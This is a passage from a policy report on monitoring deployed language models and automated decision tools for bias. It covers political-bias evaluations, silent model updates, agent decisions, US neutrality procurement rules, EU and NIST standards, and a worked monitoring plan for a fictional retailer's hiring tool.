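GPT-4o therefore judged gender stereotypes reasonably well but stereotypes about Hispanic people poorly. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that models from other companies agreed with people no better than GPT-4o overall. But on the Hispanic comparison, the largest Llama model they tried had a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's, so a provider may need different judges for different groups.

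Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In Anthropic's political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Some of this agreement is automatic. If two judges each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on

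0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Two models trained on similar text may also share a slant, in which case they would agree and both be wrong.

Disagreements between the judges are often more informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the two judges, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Both judges had the same written instructions, so part of Llama 4's low score reflects how Claude interpreted them.

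Sometimes only a person reading the examples can explain a score. When GPT-5.5 did badly on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. For political tests, the human raters should include people from across the political spectrum, and the provider should report each side's ratings separately. The provider should also keep the rated answers and test any new automated judge on them before relying on it.

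### Models that change under the same name

A deployer usually uses a language model over the internet, so the provider can change it overnight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5, labelled 15 August and 3 October. OpenAI disclosed the change, but a deployer that missed the announcement would have seen the same product name before and after.

Other things besides the model's weights can change. Anthropic regularly updates the system prompt in its own app. Businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface can write their own instructions and need not follow Anthropic's standards on political balance, so a good score for the app may not apply to their chatbots. The amount of reasoning can also affect results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use because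 that covers most usage, so a deployer that chooses a higher setting may get different results. Some products also switch models between requests. Anthropic reports that, on most interfaces, Claude Fable 5.1 passes requests flagged by its cybersecurity filter to an older model. If a log records only the product's name, a reviewer could attribute an answer to the wrong model.

Besides the model version, a deployer should log the instructions and settings behind each answer, and stay on a dated version where the provider offers one. It can also keep its own set of test questions and run them every week. Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in Turkish, and an unannounced update cuts this to 90%. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, the agency needs about 430 answers from before the update and 430 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the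 drop. A computer can collect these in minutes, but someone who reads Turkish has to check a sample of the marking.

The provider may see the text of a request without knowing its purpose. If an employer pastes in ten CVs and asks for the best three, the provider can't tell whether the applicants are real or whether the employer followed the advice. Rules on use can make this problem worse. OpenAI banned some high-stakes automated decisions, and Eloundou and colleagues gave the ban as one reason for studying bias towards users instead of towards the people a model ranks. Customers can break such a ban, and tests designed as if they obey it will miss the resulting harm. Rao and colleagues found that companies also share too little information about their models' components, which makes it harder for a deployer to trace a bias to its source.

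### Agents that screen, buy or decide for users

An agent may act for its user as well as write text, for example by shortlisting tenants, choosing a plumber or booking a flight. Reviewers can count these decisions, so selection rates and the four-fifths ratio apply again.

Published evidence on ranking gives reason for concern. Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington reported in 2024 that language models used to match CVs to jobs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests. Those models ranked documents and did not act as agents. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents bought services for customers. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, even over better ones. The researchers did not study social groups, but this preference could disadvantage small businesses that reply more slowly.

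The routine bias tests in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos 5.1 score written answers, not agents' actions. Anthropic's separate tests of agents cover malicious use, influence campaigns and attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, but not whether an agent treats groups of people differently.

A provider could test this by giving an agent the same shopping task for two invented users with different names and addresses, and comparing the prices they pay. It should use a simulated shop, because prices on real websites change from minute to minute. Monitoring real use would also fall largely to the provider, because only the provider can pool thousands of the agent's decisions. Someone who asks an agent to pick a flatmate from eight applicants sees only one decision, which cannot reveal a pattern.

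### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

Anthropic published its political test as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favour.

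The order told agencies to put these principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor's model broke the principles, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum tells agencies to obtain documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and to make sure users can report answers that break the principles.

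Neither document specifies a test or a minimum score. Vendors can show compliance partly by disclosing their system prompts and evaluations. This gives them a reason to run tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but lets them choose the test. User reports can mislead in the same way as raw complaint counts.

### The dispute over measuring neutrality

Sceptics can cite Anthropic's own statement that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The Decoder points out that OpenAI's framework reflects the company's own definitions and was designed mainly for English and the United States. A position halfway between the two main US parties may be far from the centre in another country, or in the United States ten years later.

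The choice of topics and the weight given to each can also decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A is even-handed in 98% of answers on taxes and 70% on immigration, while model B is even-handed in 80% on both. With equal weights, A scores 84% and B scores 80%. If immigration counts for four-fifths of the score because voters care more about it that year, A falls to about 76% and B scores higher. Anthropic's test weights all topics equally, which is also a choice about how much each topic should count.

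If one side of a dispute relies on a false claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equally persuasive answers would mislead people. Anthropic says Claude should stay accurate, but none of its three measures covers accuracy.

Defenders of measurement reply that people can recognise a double standard without locating the political centre. If a model writes a detailed essay for one party and refuses the same request for the other, people of any politics can see the difference. Judges from rival companies also scored models in broadly similar ways, and anyone who dislikes Anthropic's questions can change them and rerun the test.

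Another approach is to ask the public whether answers seem biased. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-leaning slant. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes smaller feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. Such ratings show whether people trust the answers, but an accurate answer can still seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

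These tests can measure refusals and unequal help well enough to show whether a new version is worse than the last, as their defenders argue, but the sceptics are right that no score proves a model neutral. A government agency buying a model should therefore ask for results by topic and by type of request, along with a separate test of factual accuracy, rather than rely on a single percentage.

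## What guidance a standards body could issue

Several standards bodies have published documents on monitoring AI systems for bias. In most of these documents, the guidance is to monitor, keep records and correct faults. Organisations decide for themselves which gaps between groups to measure, how often to measure them, and how large a gap should trigger action. A standards body could answer some of those questions and require organisations to answer the rest in writing.

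### Publication and citation in the Official Journal

A technical report only gives information. A technical specification can contain requirements, but standards bodies use it for subjects that are not yet ready for a full standard. A standard has passed a formal vote of the body's members. A European standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

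EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard written for the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft in October 2025, but it failed its first vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and lacked enough support, measured by either number of countries or population. Voting on a revised text closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 24 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the EU's Official Journal to 14 October. Between July and October, providers could follow the published standard but gained no presumption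 of conformity by doing so.

Three other documents relevant to bias are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, dates the German edition of prEN 18283, which covers bias, to November 2026. Germany's public consultation on prEN 18228, which covers risk, ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, which covers logging.

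These standards are later than planned. CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The European Union gave the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act in July 2026.

Until the Commission cites the other standards, a provider has to find its own way to comply with the rules on risk, data and logging. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists the options, which include other standards and technical solutions, such as one that an industry body recommends. Good guidance on monitoring could therefore be useful before the Commission cites it, though it would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

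The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due in September 2027, must include a template. The original act had called for a binding template by February 2026. The new template is due shortly before the first duties apply, so a standards body could help by publishing a worked example sooner.

### What the existing documents require after release

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Most of its advice on systems in use is under the heading Manage. The matching part of NIST's playbook, *Manage*, suggests that organisations monitor regularly for drift and collect feedback from groups the system may affect, including feedback on changes to the system. The framework also calls for a way to deactivate a system and for monitoring plans that cover appeals, incidents and decommissioning.

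NIST's framework sets no measure, frequency or limit. Each organisation chooses its own risk tolerance, and the playbook suggests adjusting it based on monitoring results. An employer that found a nine-point gap could raise its tolerance from five points to ten and claim to be following the advice. NIST is updating the framework and could close this loophole by requiring a written reason, and approval from outside the project, whenever an organisation raises its tolerance after an alarm.

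ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and when. If it fails to meet one of the standard's requirements, it must find the cause, act on it and check that the action worked. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has procedures, but not that its AI systems' results differ little between groups. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) notes that the standard is not intended to be cited under the AI Act.

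Two further international documents deal with bias itself. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report, describes ways to measure bias but imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers the treatment of unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers, so it is little help with a chatbot. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that TS 12791 is a specification, not a standard, and that it avoids directly addressing the disputed nature of bias.

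EN 18286 gives more detail on systems in use. The table follows the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). The drafters then worked through comments on that draft, so the published wording may differ.

| Clause | What the provider must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 Operation | Link each version to its documents and to every business supplied | Whether deployers have a channel for sending feedback, which the draft only recommends |
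| 9.3 Changes | Review planned and unintended changes, and keep the risks under recurrent review | How often, and which group gaps to compare |
| 9.4 Monitoring | Collect information until the system is no longer in use, and define what counts as a breach | Measures, number of cases, frequency and thresholds |
| 9.5 Serious incidents | Investigate, and report within 2, 10 or 15 days | What evidence links a system to discrimination |
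| 9.6 Nonconformities | Find the extent and cause, correct them, and review whether the correction worked | How long the review lasts, and what people already harmed should receive |

Clause 9.4 mentions people at particular risk of unlawful discrimination only in a note, and notes in standards impose no requirements. If the provider cannot monitor a system without the deployer's help, it must put monitoring requirements in the instructions where risk makes this necessary, but it need only "consider" including the technical details. A provider could comply by recording that it had considered including them and decided not to.

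The draft's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also looser than the AI Act's. The draft applies the two-day limit only to critical infrastructure, whereas the Act also applies it to widespread infringements. A provider that relied on the draft could take 15 days to report discrimination in several countries when the Act might allow only two.

To correct bias, a provider can usefully draw on the clause on changes, which allows it to describe planned changes in advance, with test methods and numerical limits for the results, much as a US device manufacturer can in a predetermined change control plan. The provider may set those limits for each group, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. EN 18286 is a standard for providers, so it does not cover how an employer or hospital using a system should monitor its own decisions.

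The three drafts fill in parts of this. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of prEN 18228, has a clause on collecting, reviewing and acting on information after release. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The logging draft once also covered transparency and human oversight, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists these as separate parts. Under the CEN text, logs must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Where harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. For outcomes that take a long time to appear, this requirement is much stronger than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

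The scope of prEN 18283 covers bias in data and in models, but does not mention bias that arises when staff respond differently to different groups. According to DIN, it includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. If they specify that a hiring tool should favour short commutes, they could argue that they wanted to exclude distant neighbourhoods, so this bias is outside the standard's scope. Discrimination law would still apply, but the final standard should let a reviewer question the specification.

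### What practitioners told NIST

At workshops in 2025, Rao and colleagues asked people who build, use and evaluate AI systems what makes monitoring difficult. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. NIST derived six categories of monitoring from their comments and from published research. The last column of the table gives invented examples of bias that could appear in each.

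| Category | What it checks | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Accuracy falls for one group |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | The online form fails more often on old phones |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Staff overrule scores more often for one group |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Someone feeds false records about one group into retraining |
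| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | A group gap breaks discrimination law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's wellbeing | Many employers use one tool and reject the same people |

None of NIST's definitions mentions bias. The report's only question about unequal harm to groups, a participant's question about how to detect it, comes under large-scale impacts. If an organisation gave each category to a different team, every team could assume that another was responsible for bias. Guidance should therefore treat bias as a separate topic with one named owner.

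The report found a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and tools. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others wanted performance baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, or asked how often to monitor, who should do it and who could act on the results. EN 18286 and the NIST framework leave most of these matters to each organisation.

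The report's evidence is limited because it focuses on generative AI, the organisers invited many of the participants, and the quotations come from notes. The report shows which problems experts raised but not how common those problems are, and it does not recommend methods. NIST released it in March 2026 and invited comments on how best to support people who monitor AI systems (*New Report*).

### A model guidance document

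A usable guidance document could consist of 11 clauses that every monitoring plan must fill in. To illustrate, suppose a fictional retailer buys a tool to screen applications for shop jobs. Each month 5,000 people apply. The tool recommends 30% for interview and rejects the rest automatically. Some 4,000 applicants give their sex and age on a separate form that recruiters cannot see. They include 2,000 women and 600 people aged 50 or over, of whom 80 are 60 or over.

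| Clause | What the plan must state | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The decision, the people affected, the version and the owner | Screening for shop jobs, version 4.2, owned by the head of recruitment |
| 2. What tests could not show | Each untested group, outcome or use, with the reason | Applicants of 60 or over (too few), whether rejected applicants were suitable (never observed), how recruiters use the ranking (not yet in use) |
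| 3. Measures | One main measure, any others, and the reasons | Main: gap in the share recommended for interview. Others: gap in actual invitations, and in the share of rejected applicants who were suitable |
| 4. Minimum data | The data without which the results mean little | Sex and age for at least 70% of applicants, and interviews with 40 randomly chosen rejected applicants a month |
| 5. Frequency | An interval for each group, based on volume and harm | Monthly by sex and for those of 50 or over, every six months for those of 60 or over |
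| 6. Alarm thresholds | The gap that triggers each response | Four points: investigate. Six points: stop automatic rejections |
| 7. Response times | A deadline for each response | Investigation: figures checked in 5 working days, report in 20. Stop: 1 working day |
| 8. Stop authority | Who can suspend the system, and who approves a restart | The head of legal or a named deputy. An independent reviewer confirms the correction before a restart |
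| 9. Records | What to keep, and for how long | Inputs, score, version, cut-off and recruiter's action, for two years |
| 10. Publication | What outsiders can see | Yearly counts and gaps, missing data, alarms and responses, with old reports left online |
| 11. Retirement | When permission to use the system ends | After two years unless renewed, or after two stops in a year with no cause found |

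Clause 2 connects testing with monitoring, and the monitoring clause in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has no equivalent. The retailer's past data included 240 applicants aged 60 or over, enough to detect a gap of about eight points but not one of five. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 600 applicants in that age group, and the tool will screen that many in seven and a half months. A regulator or a union can therefore use the clause to work out what to look for in the first year's report.

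The main measure in clause 3 can't show whether the tool rejects good candidates, so clause 4 adds the random interviews. The retailer draws from all rejected applicants, because offering extra interviews based on age or sex could be unlawful. The interviewers do not see the scores. At half an hour each, 480 interviews a year take 240 hours.

The interviews are a weak check, but without them the retailer would learn nothing about the people it turned away. If about 20% of the rejected applicants turn out to be suitable, a year of interviews can reliably detect a difference of about ten points between women and men. For people aged 50 or over, who would make up about 72 of the 480, the difference would have to be about 14 points.

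Clause 5 uses a simple rule:

months between checks = 600 / applicants from the group each month

The shortest interval is one month. The longest depends on the harm, and is six months here because the retailer can't easily give back a job that has gone to someone else. For applicants aged 60 or over, the rule gives seven and a half months, so the six-month limit applies. About ten applicants a month ask for an adjustment because of a disability. The rule would give five years for this group, so a reviewer reads each of their rejections instead.

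The higher threshold in clause 6 comes from the four-fifths ratio. If the tool recommends 30% of other applicants and 24% of the group, the gap is six points and the ratio is 0.80. If there were no real gap, chance would push some group's measured gap over the lower threshold of four points about twice in five years, and over six points about once in 40 years. A real gap of five points has roughly a 70% chance of crossing the lower threshold at each check. A retailer worried about smaller gaps could use a cumulative chart.

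The response in clause 7 needs staff, because recruiters must read 3,500 more applications a month if automatic rejections stop. At three minutes each, that takes 175 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The plan has to name the people who would do this work, or the head of legal will hesitate to stop the tool. For every month the tool kept running with a six-point gap, 36 applicants aged 50 or over would miss out on an interview.

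The two years in clause 9 allow three months to fill a job, a year to see whether the new employee stays, and nine months to analyse the results.

### Process rules or numerical limits

The documents described so far contain rules about process. These rules suit many uses, but an organisation can follow them all and still have a large gap between groups. A numerical limit on that gap is easier to enforce, though one number rarely suits every system.

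The four-fifths ratio shows why. A benefits system that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.84, so it passes, although it refuses members of the second group four times as often. An employer with few vacancies that hires 2.0% of applicants from one group and 1.5% from another has a ratio of 0.75, so it fails, even though the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

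A standards body could instead set numerical requirements: a minimum precision for measurements, a maximum interval between checks and a maximum delay before a response. It could also give a default for the acceptable gap, such as the retailer's six points, and let organisations depart from it if they publish their reasons. An organisation could still choose a generous limit, but its customers and critics would know that it had.

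The numbers also need to be revised more often than the text around them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Manheim and colleagues that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. If the numbers were in an annex, the body could update them without reopening the whole document.

### One general standard or one for each sector

Participants in NIST's workshops said that monitoring is specific to each use, and some complained that this made common tools hard to build. A general standard can require an organisation to name an outcome label, but only people who know the field can decide whether the label for a hospital model should be a diagnosis, a readmission or a death.

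In February 2026 the members of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, were voting on whether to start work on TS 26312, a specification on bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. According to ETUC, it would cover buying, introducing and monitoring these systems, so it would address deployers, whom EN 18286 largely leaves out.

If every sector had its own standard, a company that sells one ranking model to employers, landlords and colleges would have to follow three documents with different terms. Experts who can write standards are also scarce. EN 18286 took a year to get from public draft to citation, and the same committee is still working on the other standards. A general document with the 11 clauses, plus a short annex for each sector, would need less work. The annex for hiring could list suitable measures and the longest interval allowed between checks, and the annex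 for hospitals could set a much shorter interval for sepsis alerts.

### Self-declaration or outside assessment

Under the AI Act, the providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the provider knows the system best, but the provider also has the most to lose from a bad result. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

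Outside assessment alone does not solve this, as New York's hiring audits showed. An assessor who checks documents can confirm that a monitoring plan exists without finding out whether the gaps in it are correct.

Having an outsider recalculate the results would be more useful. The retailer would give an assessor a year of scores, decisions and group data in confidence, then compare the gaps the assessor finds with the published ones. Where Article 4a of the AI Act forbids sharing the group data, the assessor would have to work from counts. Guidance could reserve this check for systems that can do serious harm and any system that has been stopped. Other organisations could declare their own compliance, provided they published the counts behind their figures.

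### The burden on small firms

Monthly checks would waste a small firm's time. Suppose a firm receives 200 applications a year, half of them from women, and interviews about 30% of applicants. With a full year of data, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 percentage points or more between the interview rates for men and women. Chance alone would often trigger an alert set at four points, and a year without alerts would be only weak evidence that the system treats men and women equally.

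If 50 such firms use the same tool and send their counts to the provider, the provider can detect a gap of less than three points in the pooled data. Guidance should therefore give the statistical work to the provider and ask each small firm to keep logs, send counts, pass on complaints and stop the tool when told to. The firm should also read a sample of rejected applications to catch problems in its own office.

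The guidance should base lighter duties for providers on how many people their systems affect and how seriously. The EU's AI Act lightens some duties for small and medium-sized firms, and an amendment extended several of these measures to somewhat larger companies. But a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its system can do, because a provider with 20 employees may sell a tool that screens a million applicants a year.

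### Should technical committees settle questions of discrimination?

Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. Legislators left hard questions about bias unanswered. The standards bodies must either answer them themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek agreement among groups with opposed interests, which may be impossible. The result could be a standard too vague to guide anyone or too rigid to suit the variety of AI systems and social values.

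Standards committees also keep drafts confidential for much of their development, and members of the public usually have to pay to read them. DIN, for example, charges at least €173.40 for the German draft on risk. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the Commission's part in setting AI standards. The group's concerns include how transparent and inclusive the process is. Technical committees are especially unlikely to include the people most at risk from a biased benefits system.

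Supporters of standards answer that somebody has to supply the detail. A parliament can't rewrite a law each time a better statistical test appears, and without a standard each provider would settle the same questions alone and in private. Davis and Schmidt accept much of this, noting that standards add legal certainty and that criticising the legislators' decision is easier than finding an alternative within the EU's system. The Commission has also told the two bodies to gather expertise on fundamental rights.

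A presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law. The court need not accept a standards committee's view of what is fair.

Much of the disagreement disappears if committees decide how to measure a gap and leave others to decide how large a gap is acceptable. A committee of engineers can use statistics to determine whether 240 applicants are enough to detect a five-point gap. Legislators, courts and equality bodies should decide whether a gap of that size is tolerable, after hearing from the people affected. The objection is valid against a fixed limit on the acceptable gap, but it is a weak reason to reject rules on data, deadlines or the authority to stop a system.

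The division is imperfect because some technical choices determine whose treatment gets examined. The retailer's 600-applicant rule is statistically sound, but it would have left disabled applicants out of the checks if the plan had not added a review of individual cases. A committee that sets such a rule should publish a list of the groups the rule is likely to leave out, and consult those groups before voting.
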